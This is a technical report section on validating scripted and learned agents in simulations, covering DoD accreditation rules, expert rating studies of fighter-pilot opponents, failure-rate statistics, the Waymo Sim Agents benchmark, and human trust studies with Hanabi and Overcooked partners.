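Someone who has read the exit rule can predict when the agent in *60 Seconds!* will leave, but needs validation to know whether a person would leave at that moment. Gotojuch's agent reached the exit much less often than human players did. A designer who wants a beatable rival might accept that gap, but it would be a serious fault in a model meant to estimate how many players will finish a new level.

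### Validity for a stated use

David, Fachada and Rosa argue in *Verifying and Validating Simulations* that verification and validation cannot be considered apart from a simulation's purpose. The US Department of Defense (DoD) builds the same principle into the definitions in its instruction covering all DoD simulations (DoD, 2024). It defines verification as checking that a model matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the model is acceptable for that use.

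The statement of intended use has to cover the kind of problem, how people will run the model and which outputs they will rely on, because the same code can be valid for one use and invalid for another. In the Atlatl script, for example, infantry attack any enemy on an adjacent hexagon, whatever the odds. This may be good enough for an opponent that teaches beginners how the game works. An analyst who wanted to estimate losses in a real attack on a city would need evidence that real commanders decide in a similar way, and they probably don't.

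DoD also requires a record of the exact version, the acceptance criteria, the data sources and the known limitations. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Under the instruction, however, the choice of methods is flexible, and the effort need only be proportionate to the importance and risk of the decision. Twenty years earlier, Goerger (2004), in *Validating computational human behavior models*, complained that the process for validating behavioural models was not well defined.

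Stricter rules apply when simulation results are used in place of live trials of new equipment. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. Validators must state the range of conditions they tested, because a simulation can be valid under some conditions and not others. Where no live data exist, they must discuss the results in light of that limitation, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation.

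The ban on reusing data applies to both scripted and learned agents. A developer who adjusts a script until it reproduces a field exercise can't cite that exercise as evidence for the script. Black and Darken evaluated their hybrid on the ten scenarios used in training, which would break a similar rule for scenarios, although they were measuring performance and did not claim to have validated anything.

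DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets separate rules for testing military systems that contain AI. Some of these rules would suit simulated opponents well, such as the requirements that testers keep test data developers never see and evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions. But the manual covers systems under test, not the agents that populate a simulation, and as issued in December 2024 it excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. Learned opponents therefore seem to fall under the general simulation rules, with no procedure specific to how they were trained.

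DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, includes continuous and adversarial testing among its methods. Both would help with the weaknesses of learned policies described earlier, though this guidebook, too, is about real autonomous systems.

### Reading rules and testing outputs

Toubman, drawing on earlier literature, describes four types of validation method. Informal methods rely on expert judgement, static methods examine a model's structure without running it, dynamic methods run the model and evaluate its output, and formal methods use mathematical proof. A team can use all four on a small script. With a large neural network, reading its structure reveals little and proofs are very difficult, so most of the evidence has to come from running it.

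Suppose the specification for the Atlatl infantry calls for a defensive posture when the agent's side has less total health than the enemy, and the programmer reverses the comparison in the script. A reviewer can quickly find the mistake by checking the code against the specification. A neural network has no line of code for this rule, so although its developers can check the reward, the inputs and the training code, they have to test the trained policy to find out whether its units become more cautious when their side is losing.

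Reviewers can read a script's code, which helps with verification, but a script that passes review may still carry out its developers' mistaken idea of how infantry behave. For example, reading the code can't establish whether real commanders change their posture because of total losses across the battlefield. Reviewers need outside evidence for that, such as doctrine, exercise records or the judgement of experienced officers.

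Reading an agent's model may not reveal how the agent will behave. Toubman wanted to compare fighter models written by professionals with models assembled by an algorithm. All of them were readable finite-state machines, but Toubman reports being unable to predict by inspection whether the two groups would behave comparably, because their behaviour depended so heavily on what other aircraft did. Human pilots therefore had to fly against the models to compare them.

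Access to the rules helps more after a change. For example, the possible edit to the Atlatl script mentioned earlier would make a unit defensive only when its side is more than 10% behind. This can change the unit's posture only in positions where its side is behind by 10% or less. Testers can concentrate on those positions, and earlier evidence about single decisions in other positions still holds. Evidence about whole games is less secure, because one changed decision can lead to positions that never came up before.

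Retraining a network can change the policy's decision in any position. The DoD requires test plans to identify the regression testing and validation that training makes necessary. Regression testing means repeating old tests to check that what used to work still does.

After an agent is retrained, results from the old version can only help predict how the new one will behave. Developers can check how reliable that prediction is by measuring how often the two policies choose different actions. If they choose the same action in 9,990 of 10,000 test positions, the old results probably still apply in most respects, though the ten exceptions might include the only positions where a missile was approaching. Repeating a study that needed sixteen pilots and five instructors after every training run is much harder than rerunning an automated test.

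### How reliable are experts who watch?

In face validation, experts watch an agent and judge whether its behaviour is reasonable. They can do this equally well with a script or a network. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, tested how reliable such judgements are. They showed simulated soldiers in MANA, an agent-based combat simulation, to 182 US Army infantry lieutenants and captains who had experience of urban warfare.

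The officers watched two attacks and one defence in a model of a training village at Fort Benning. They answered 159 questions adapted from the forms the Army uses to evaluate real infantry. Some officers used a pass/fail scale, while others used a five-point or seven-point scale. The researchers told some of them that the display showed real soldiers and others that it showed a simulation.

Four patterns in the answers counted as bias:

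- **Confirmation bias** (55 officers, 30%): an officer's overall verdict was out of line with the same officer's scores for the parts.
- **Anchoring** (30 officers, 16%): after an initial good or bad verdict, more than 90% of an officer's later verdicts went the same way, although the performance was mixed.
- **Performance bias** (23 officers, 13%): an officer gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions.
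- **Contrast bias** (5 officers, 3%): an officer became noticeably harsher or more lenient partway through.

In total, 97 officers (53%) showed at least one of these patterns, but the evidence doesn't fully justify the labels. An officer who thinks one fatal mistake outweighs ten correct drills will rate the whole below the average of its parts, which may be sound judgement. Goerger and colleagues themselves suggest letting experts weight the parts. They classed one officer as showing performance bias although he answered only 16 questions, because he felt, perhaps rightly, that the simulation didn't provide enough information.

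Officers who had watched the same events disagreed with each other, which is harder to excuse. Goerger and colleagues found inconsistent distributions of answers for 50 of the 159 questions.

The response scale also affected the verdict. The researchers converted all answers to a range from 0 to 1 and counted 0.667 or more as a pass and less than 0.5 as a fail. For the skills of individual soldiers, the two groups with the pass/fail scale gave mean scores of 0.82 and 0.92. The four groups with finer scales gave means between 0.48 and 0.67, so one group narrowly failed behaviour that another passed easily.

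Part of this gap comes from how the two scales are scored. If ten officers consider the behaviour just acceptable, their mean is 1.0 on the pass/fail scale, but only 0.67 on the seven-point scale if each chooses five. Pass/fail answers were more consistent and more accurate for whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale did better on the small steps within a task. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with their own answer key.

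Removing the 97 officers roughly halved the average error, from −0.372 to −0.188. Some of that improvement came from the selection itself, because the researchers had used consistency and accuracy scores to identify some of the biased officers. The remedy also discards more than half of the experts. The other proposals seem more practical: better training for the experts, a written description of what each point on the scale means, and software that warns experts when their overall verdict doesn't fit their detailed scores.

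The officers judged what they saw on the screen, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed more if they had read the agents' rules. It does show the weakness of relying on face validation for a script, because readable rules can't make the experts' judgements more reliable if the experts only watch the agent run.

### Written and generated fighters compared

Toubman used a more structured form of face validation to test whether dynamic scripting, the rule-selection method from the previous section, could produce suitable opponents for fighter pilots. The starting point was four models written by professionals, each controlling a team of four aircraft. Toubman divided them into their states and added small variants, such as a turn in the opposite direction. The algorithm then tried out combinations over 80 automated fights, and the version of each state with the highest weight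 went into the finished model. This produced four generated models, which no longer changed. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Five teams of four F-16 pilots flew against the models in random order, without knowing which ones the algorithm had generated.
2. Toubman selected 16 recordings, eight from each of two teams that had faced all eight models.
3. Five weapons instructors each watched ten recordings and rated the opponents from 1 to 5 on nine items.
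4. An equivalence test compared the ratings of the written and generated models on each item.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any difference is small. An ordinary significance test would not have been enough, since it can fail to find a difference simply because there are too few ratings. To test for equivalence, the researcher chooses a margin $\delta$ and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two means. The ratings count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

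| Item rated | Written | Generated | 90% interval for the difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forced pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | −0.637 to 0.208 | 0.798 | Equivalent |
| 2. Forced pilots to change how they used missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | −0.758 to 0.234 | 0.944 | Equivalent |
| 3. Came within "factor range" | 3.18 | 3.92 | −1.251 to −0.225 | 1.000 | Different |
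| 4. Threatened pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | −0.866 to −0.032 | 0.800 | Undecided |
| 5. Reacted to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | −0.432 to 0.170 | 0.590 | Equivalent |
| 6. Reacted to the reach of the pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | −0.953 to −0.214 | 0.725 | Different |
| 7. Moved realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | −0.247 to 0.483 | 0.697 | Equivalent |
| 8. Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | −0.448 to 0.246 | 0.677 | Equivalent |
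| 9. Tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | −0.122 to 0.502 | 0.604 | Equivalent |

On the first item, the written models averaged 0.21 points lower than the generated ones. The interval from −0.637 to 0.208 is inside the range from −0.798 to 0.798, so the ratings are equivalent by this test.

The third item asked whether the opponents came within "factor range", roughly close enough that the pilots had to deal with them. The written models scored 0.74 points lower on average. The equivalence test's interval reaches −1.251, beyond the margin of −1.000, so the test doesn't establish equivalence. Because that alone doesn't prove a difference, Toubman also ran an ordinary test for one. Its 95% interval, from −1.353 to −0.124, excludes zero, which indicates a difference. On the fourth item, the 95% interval just includes zero, so the data show neither equivalence nor a difference.

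The generated opponents had higher ratings on both items that differed. Toubman takes this as a good sign because they seem to have been more challenging. That argument supports their value for training, but a more challenging opponent isn't necessarily more realistic. One instructor, who didn't know which models were which, found some of the generated aircraft's manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no obvious tactical advantage.

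The count of six equivalent items depends heavily on the margins. Toubman calculated them from the ratings themselves:

$$\delta = 4.58\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $n$ is the average number of ratings for each kind of model. For the first item, $s$ is about 0.89 and $n$ is 26, which gives a margin of 0.80. The margin is wider when the instructors' ratings are more scattered, and it doesn't depend on how large a difference would matter to a trainee. If training specialists had chosen a margin of half a point in advance, only items 5, 7 and 8 would have passed. With a margin of one point, every item except the third would have passed.

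The instructors' individual ratings were also less consistent than their averaged ratings. Toubman reports an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently the instructors rated the recordings, of 0.651 (95% interval 0.494 to 0.770). This counts as moderate agreement, but it applies to the average of five instructors' ratings. The equivalence tests used individual ratings, for which the same data imply a correlation of only about 0.27.

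Those ratings were also not independent. Each item had up to 52 ratings, but they came from 16 fights involving two teams of pilots, with several instructors rating the same fight. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, which weakens the findings of both difference and equivalence.

Toubman compared the generated models with the written models, not with real enemy pilots, and argues that the written models' development had already validated them to some extent. But the written models averaged only 2.86 out of 5 for intelligence, so a generated model could match them without being very convincing. Toubman had considered measuring whether pilots improved more after training against one kind of opponent than against the other, which would be much closer to the intended use. That would have required choosing a task, a measure of skill and a training schedule, and Toubman used the ratings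 instead.

Toubman concludes that the generated models are valid for training to a moderate extent. This seems fair for these models, but the conclusion does not carry over to neural policies. Every state in a generated model came from a professional's model or was a close variant of one, so large departures from normal behaviour were unlikely. A neural policy trained from scratch is not limited in this way. The same validation procedure would still work for a neural policy, because the instructors needed only recordings and did not have to inspect the models.

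### What a clean test record can prove

Experts can watch only a few fights, whereas a computer can run thousands and count failures automatically. Suppose a team runs 300 independent tests in which an agent must turn away from an approaching missile, and it never fails. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

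$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in less than about 1% of such tests. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation is the same for a script and a network, and it doesn't require understanding either. But the 300 tests have to be independent draws from the situations of interest. A team that runs ten scenarios 30 times each learns much more about those ten than about others. If the agent fails in none of them, the upper limit on the share of all scenarios in which it can fail is still about 26%. Repeating a scenario 300 times amounts to one test if the agent is deterministic and the simulation always starts from the same random seed.

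The limit can also be misleading if developers keep retraining until a version passes. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If developers train 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. They can avoid this problem by testing the chosen policy again on new scenarios. DoD's requirement for test data that developers never see serves the same purpose.

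All these limits apply only to the scenarios the team sampled, in the simulator it used. DoD distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic error, which doesn't. The simulator flaws described earlier are systematic errors.

### Scoring traffic agents against recorded driving

Developers of traffic agents have a great advantage over developers of military agents because they have recordings of real traffic. In *Sim Agents*, a public challenge run by the self-driving car company Waymo, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic. They must simulate 32 different versions of how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians move over the next eight seconds. Waymo then compares these versions with what actually happened.

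Some measures concern motion, such as speed and acceleration. Others concern interactions, such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object, or the map, such as whether a vehicle left the road or ran a red light. For each measure, the scoring program uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour was. The overall realism score is a weighted average of these estimates.

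Suppose a car approaches a crossing, and at a certain moment it is braking in 8 of the 32 simulations and driving on in the rest. The estimated probability of what the recorded driver did is then about 0.25 if the driver braked and about 0.75 if the driver went on. Real drivers sometimes brake in this situation and sometimes drive on, but the recording contains only one of these outcomes. Even a perfect simulator therefore can't reach 1, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that an agent is 78% realistic.

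This way of scoring can put a simple rule-based driver at a disadvantage. If its rules always produce the same action in the same situation, all 32 simulations will be nearly identical, and whenever the recorded driver did something else, the estimated probability of the recorded action will be close to zero. This consistency makes the driver easy to predict but a poor model of a varied population. A developer can reduce the problem by giving each simulated driver a different preferred speed or following distance, so a fair comparison with learned agents should include rule-based drivers that vary in this way.

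The best learned agents now score almost the same. SMART-R1 ranks first with 78.58 out of 100 on Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, an unofficial list with entries up to January 2026. Nine other entries score at least 78.2. Another list on the site, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, gives a best score of 78.65 without naming the method. These figures are second-hand and the gaps are small, so they don't establish which method is best.

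A single score can also hide faults that matter for a particular use. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* uses the Waymo challenge to examine whether one number can capture how human-like a driving policy is. Two agents could have the same average if one drives at realistic speeds but collides too often and the other rarely collides but accelerates strangely. A team testing collision avoidance should look at the collision results separately. A researcher estimating the length of the queue when a lane closes needs to simulate hours of traffic, and agents that move realistically for eight seconds may not produce a realistic queue.

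Waymo meets one of the DoD's conditions, since entrants can't see the recorded outcomes for the test scenes. It also limits entrants to three submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem. Developers want simulated traffic to test new driving software, and Waymo requires entrants to keep the test car's model separate so that a new version could replace it. But the people in the recordings were reacting to the cars that were there. If the new software brakes much harder at yellow lights, the recordings may contain very few examples of how the driver behind would respond.

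## Do people trust scripted agents more than learned ones?

Validation can establish whether an agent suits a particular use, but people may trust the agent much more or much less than the evidence justifies. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues use a definition from research on automation, in which trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the agent can do. It should also vary with the situation, a property researchers call resolution, because an agent may be good at some things and bad at others.

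In the card game Hanabi, for example, players often have to decide whether a hint means one of their own hidden cards is safe to play. Suppose a partner's hints of this kind are right 60% of the time. A player who expects 90% trusts the partner too much, and one who expects 30% trusts it too little. If the hints are right 90% of the time early in the game and 30% later on, a player who expects 60% throughout is right on average but trusts the partner too little early and too much later.

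Most studies ask people to rate their trust in an agent or to say which agent they would rather work with. These answers measure reported trust and preference, which can differ from reliance. People rely on an agent when they act on what it tells them, such as by playing a card it hints at. A player may rely on a partner they distrust because they have no better information, or prefer a partner who is more fun to play with but less likely to win.

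### The 2021 Hanabi experiment

In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with a learned partner and to like it more. They chose an agent trained with Other-Play, which is meant to prevent private codes for hints, because it had the best published results with unfamiliar partners. Their scripted agent, SmartBot, had the highest published score among rule-based agents playing with copies of themselves.

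Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which agent was which. After each game, participants rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, and at the end they compared the two agents on eight questions.

The type of agent made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709). In the final comparison, however, participants clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on mental workload, and their comments suggest this was because some found Other-Play undemanding after they had given up trying to work with it.

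One experienced player scored 70 out of a possible 75 over three games with Other-Play, then 35 with SmartBot, and still reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Scores generally rose from the first set of games to the second, so practice should have raised the SmartBot score. Two other participants made the same choice, one after scoring 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, the other after scoring 68 and 48. Siu and colleagues picked out these three because each had played at least one nearly perfect game with Other-Play, so they are not typical, but they show that people can prefer the agent they score worse with.

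The 19 self-rated experts rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that plays strangely. They also report that experience correlated significantly with higher scores for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. This adds little support for their explanation, because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are nearly the same.

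The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on preference. Participants chose SmartBot when asked at the end which agent they trusted more. But the type of agent had no significant effect on how they rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game. The direct comparison may have revealed a difference too small to detect in separate ratings.

### Why people may have preferred SmartBot

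The participants could judge SmartBot only by its moves, because they never saw its rules and did not know which partner had any. A neural network that made the same moves should therefore have earned the same ratings, so the ratings are not evidence that people trust scripts because scripts are readable.

SmartBot's author built in conventions that people commonly use, so its moves suit human players. Other-Play's training assumes a partner trained for the same purpose. As Siu and colleagues point out, human players don't learn that way, and they usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. Some Other-Play agents also develop private codes despite their training. The experiment therefore compared a partner with a familiar style to one with a strange style. With only one agent of each kind, it can't separate the effect of style from that of learning.

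The study measured "predictability" by asking participants whether the agent was a reliable teammate, and did not test whether they could predict either agent. A partner that discards a useful card at every opportunity is predictable but unreliable. Even a direct question about predictability would have measured only people's impressions, which can be wrong, as they were for the review classifier in Schuff and colleagues' experiment.

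The lack of a significant difference in scores also doesn't show that people did equally well with both agents. Some participants' total scores were more than 25 points higher with one agent than with the other, so a study of 29 people could easily have missed an average difference of a few points.

### What the 2025 follow-up found

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 participants. Three were rule-based: SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The other five were learned: Other-Play, a related agent called Any-Play, and three versions of an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game of each set was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average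 score.

After each set, participants rated eight statements. Two were about how well the participant and the agent were playing. The other six covered teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and how the team would do in a future game, and the researchers added the answers to these into a single teamwork rating with a maximum of 35. The rating broadly measures how people felt about a partner, so we can't tell from it whether they trusted an agent they disliked for other reasons.

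The Off-Belief agents earned some of the highest ratings, higher than the scripted agents. In the simplest version, a hint that a card is red means only that the card is red, with no hidden instruction. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. None of these agents had trained with people or on records of human games, so people can like a learned partner better than a scripted one even without such training.

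SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in the new study. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with earlier work, but their 2021 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The new participants' lower experience may explain the difference, since the novices in 2021 also rated the two agents similarly. Only 93 of the 241 new participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, whereas 19 of the 29 in 2021 rated their experience above 5.

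The main purpose of the study was to find out whether developers could predict people's ratings from measurements made without people. The researchers had the agents play many games with each other and correlated several measures of their play with the teamwork ratings. They did this with and without RandomBot, whose extreme values had a large effect on the results:

| Measure | Correlation with RandomBot | Correlation without RandomBot |
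|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Agent's score with separately trained versions of itself | not applicable | 0.234 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Diversity of the agent's actions | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

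Siu and colleagues conclude that action diversity and the ability to work with other AI agents predict people's preferences better than the score people achieve. The table supports this only in part. With RandomBot excluded, an agent's score with separately trained versions of itself predicts preferences slightly better than the human team's score, but its score with unrelated agents does not predict them. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best scores with unrelated agents, but people rated them low.

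All these correlations are also modest. Without RandomBot, action diversity accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings and the human team's score for about 4%. The score may predict ratings poorly partly because it is noisy. Each participant's average came from only three games, so it depended on the deal and the participant's own skill. The measures from AI games averaged out much of this luck, but each takes a single value per agent, which leaves only seven values once RandomBot is removed. Any trait that the three popular Off-Belief agents happen to share will then correlate with high ratings, whether or not people care about it.

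Action diversity is the entropy of all the actions an agent takes over many games, while the entropy in the first section of this report concerned a single situation. An agent that always makes the same move in the same situation is predictable, but it can still have high action diversity if it meets varied situations and responds to each differently. An agent that discards on every turn has zero diversity and would be a terrible partner. But diversity isn't enough by itself, because RandomBot had the most of any agent and the lowest ratings.

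Siu and colleagues suggest that people like a varied partner in Hanabi but might want a repetitive one in other work, such as on an assembly line. They also measured how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. Ratings were highest at intermediate values, which fits the idea that a team needs some balance. People gave low ratings both to RandomBot, whose moves were almost unrelated to its partner's, and to HolmesBot and Any-Play, whose moves were the most closely tied to their partner's.

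Obvious mistakes are a more direct explanation for some of the low ratings. During the games, participants could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. Of the card plays they flagged, 43% involved a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. Of the discards they flagged, 13% involved a card that it had enough information to identify as playable.

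On the fitted line, the teamwork rating falls by 9 points for each extra percentage point of such discards. This is an extrapolation, because every agent except RandomBot made this mistake on at most 0.5% of its turns when playing with other agents. Among these seven agents, the two scripted ones made it most often, so rules written by people do not guarantee moves that look sensible to people.

### Learned partners trained for human play

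A newer Hanabi experiment also seems to favour scripts. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the person averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. On the predictability item, the person and the rule-based agent both scored 3.7, and the learned agent 2.3.

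But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and Attig and colleagues expected it to play badly with anyone else. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) had found that most agents trained this way play well only with partners they met in training, though one training partner led to a much more general policy. The low rating is therefore better evidence about the choice of training partner than about learned agents in general.

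Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed how much better a learned partner can become with more varied training. They used a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as possible. The method has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents from different seeds, each with a copy of itself. Save every agent at three points: before training, halfway to its final score and fully trained.
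2. Freeze the resulting 96 partners and train a new agent to work with all of them.

The different seeds give the new agent practice with different habits, such as passing on the left or the right, and the saved stages give it practice with beginners. In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than three alternatives, including one that had trained with a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred it to all three. The new agent used the two cooking pots almost equally often, as people did, while the others strongly favoured one pot. Participants noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

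Here, too, participants significantly preferred one agent to another even though the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. The preferred agent was trained with the imitation of human players, and the other was trained within a group of agents. Strouse and colleagues did not test a scripted partner, so their results can't be used to rank scripted agents against learned ones.

Developers can also use human data during training to keep an agent's style close to people's. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) does this for Hanabi. In two large experiments with human players, its agent did better than one trained to partner with an imitation of human play. Siu and colleagues could not include this agent in their follow-up because its developers had not released it. The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of human data.

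A learned partner can also be easy to work with because it is consistent. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), an Overcooked study with 130 participants, describes a learned agent that always went anticlockwise round one kitchen. People adapted to it effortlessly without needing to know why it took that route, and they rated it slightly above the paper's own, more flexible method.

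Control may matter separately from predictability. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people were more likely to choose a learned partner whose behaviour they could adjust than one with fixed or hidden settings. But they did not find the adjustable partner significantly more predictable than the one whose fixed settings they could see.

### From ratings to behaviour

Neither Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues measured how often people acted on each agent's hints. The closest measure of reliance comes from *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), which let people decide whether to keep a partner. Participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. A player earns one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

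In the last of three experiments by McKee and colleagues, 301 people played one game with a learned agent, then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. The payoffs were changed for this experiment so that nobody could lose points. How warm and competent the agent had seemed predicted people's choices better than the score did. The experiment measured behaviour as well as ratings, but the behaviour was a single choice to continue, and the study had no scripted agent for comparison.

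An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why people may prefer an erratic agent. McKee and colleagues trained selfish agents, which took coins of either colour, and considerate agents, which avoided the other player's coins. They made one agent of each type clumsy by replacing half of its chosen moves. People preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones, and preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the competent one. A selfish agent that makes fewer mistakes takes more of the other player's coins, so competence doesn't make it a more desirable partner.

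People's beliefs about an agent can also affect how they treat it. *When Trust Collides* (2025) used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. In the early rounds, participants cooperated less with an opponent described as a rule-based AI than with one described as a large language model. They expected the rule-based opponent to be predictable and betrayed it to find out how it would respond. Trainees may test a scripted opponent for weaknesses in much the same way. The Hanabi experiments could not have found this effect of beliefs because participants did not know how their partners worked.

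### When trust in a readable agent is a mistake

The player who scored 70 with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot still chose SmartBot as the better partner. For scoring points, Other-Play looked like the better choice, but three games are not much evidence. The whole group's scores did not show a reliable difference, so the gap would probably have been much smaller in the next three games. If the player wanted an enjoyable game, it made sense to choose SmartBot because it was easier to understand, even if that meant scoring fewer points.

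Trust involves an expectation about what the agent will achieve, so it can be mistaken in a way that such a preference can't. Suppose a player would average 17 points with SmartBot and 20 with Other-Play. If the player chooses SmartBot because it seems more likely to bring a high score, their trust is misplaced, whereas a player who knows the averages and still chooses SmartBot has accepted an average score three points lower.

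Readable rules can encourage this kind of error by making an agent seem better understood than it is. For example, an instructor who had read both rules of the red fighter that kept switching between attack and defence might still trust it to finish a defensive turn. That trust would be justified for each rule alone but not for how the two interact.

Someone can also understand a rule and trust it for the wrong purpose. Suppose every simulated driver in a traffic model brakes at a yellow light. An instructor teaching beginners can rely on that and may want it. A researcher estimating how many cars enter the junction after the light changes should trust the model much less, because some real drivers speed up. A learned model whose developers have checked it against recordings of that junction may give a better estimate, even if nobody can interpret its weights.

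## What does the evidence say about using these agents in decision support?

A city may use a researcher's estimate of how many cars enter a junction after a yellow light to decide how long the yellow should last. If every driver in the researcher's model brakes, a short yellow would look safe, and the city might then shorten it at a junction where real drivers speed up.

An unrealistic action is easiest to catch by watching the simulation itself. An observer might notice that no agent ever speeds up, but a table of average results doesn't show this, and the official who makes the decision may see only a recommendation. Military staffs face the same problem when they use simulations to compare courses of action, the candidate plans for an operation.

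### Three uses with different requirements

An analyst may want to compare several plans against the same opponent, find a plan that nobody has considered, or forecast what a real opponent will do.

To compare plans fairly, the analyst needs the opponent to follow the same policy each time, so that differences in the results come from the plans. A script or a frozen network can do this, but a network that the developers retrain between plans can't. It also helps if the analyst can inspect the opponent, because this can reveal which of its behaviors the ranking of the plans depends on. Being able to predict the opponent's moves is less useful, and the comparison doesn't require it.

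A learned opponent may also do badly against a plan unlike any in its training. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 works on AI in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, describes RL as a powerful way to solve games with fixed rules that generalises poorly to new scenarios. An unusual plan could therefore succeed in the simulation just because the network has no sensible response to it.

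When an agent is used to find new plans, predictability has little value because the analyst wants to be surprised. The analyst still needs to know why a new plan works, since it may exploit a flaw in the simulator. Replaying the plan and changing one element at a time can often show why, without anyone inspecting the network's weights. But the policy has a response to every situation and a replay records only one sequence of moves, so a staff that copies those moves will have no guidance if the enemy does something else.

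An agent used for forecasting needs to act as the real opponent would. An analyst may be able to predict exactly what a script will do and still get a poor forecast of the opponent. Readable rules help mainly because a specialist can check them against what is known of the opponent's doctrine. A policy trained by RL does whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, so its behavior is a good forecast only if the real opponent has similar goals, information and skill.

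### A plan that works against only one response

Suppose Blue has to cross a river that has a northern and a southern bridge, and Red holds a reserve between them. Red's script sends the reserve to whichever bridge Blue attacks first. Blue's staff is considering two plans:

- **Direct attack:** the whole force attacks the northern bridge.
- **Feint:** a small force attacks the northern bridge, and the main force crosses in the south an hour later.

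The staff simulates each plan 10,000 times. The direct attack wins 60% of the games and the feint wins 90%, with a margin of error of at most about one percentage point. The feint wins so often because the reserve goes north every time.

A real Red commander might wait for more reports before moving the reserve. Suppose the feint wins only 20% of the time if the reserve is still there to meet the southern attack, because Blue has divided its force. The direct attack still wins 60%, since there is only one attack to respond to. If $q$ is the probability that Red sees through the feint, the feint's chance of success is

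$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.2\,q = 0.9 - 0.7\,q$$

This falls below 60% once $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Because the script fixes $q$ at zero, running another million games would make the 90% figure more precise but would not help the staff estimate $q$.

An analyst who reads the script with this question in mind will find the problem quickly, and can change the rule and rerun the comparison. A network trained only against direct attacks might respond the same way, but with no rule to read, the analyst would have to discover this by testing feints of different sizes and timings.

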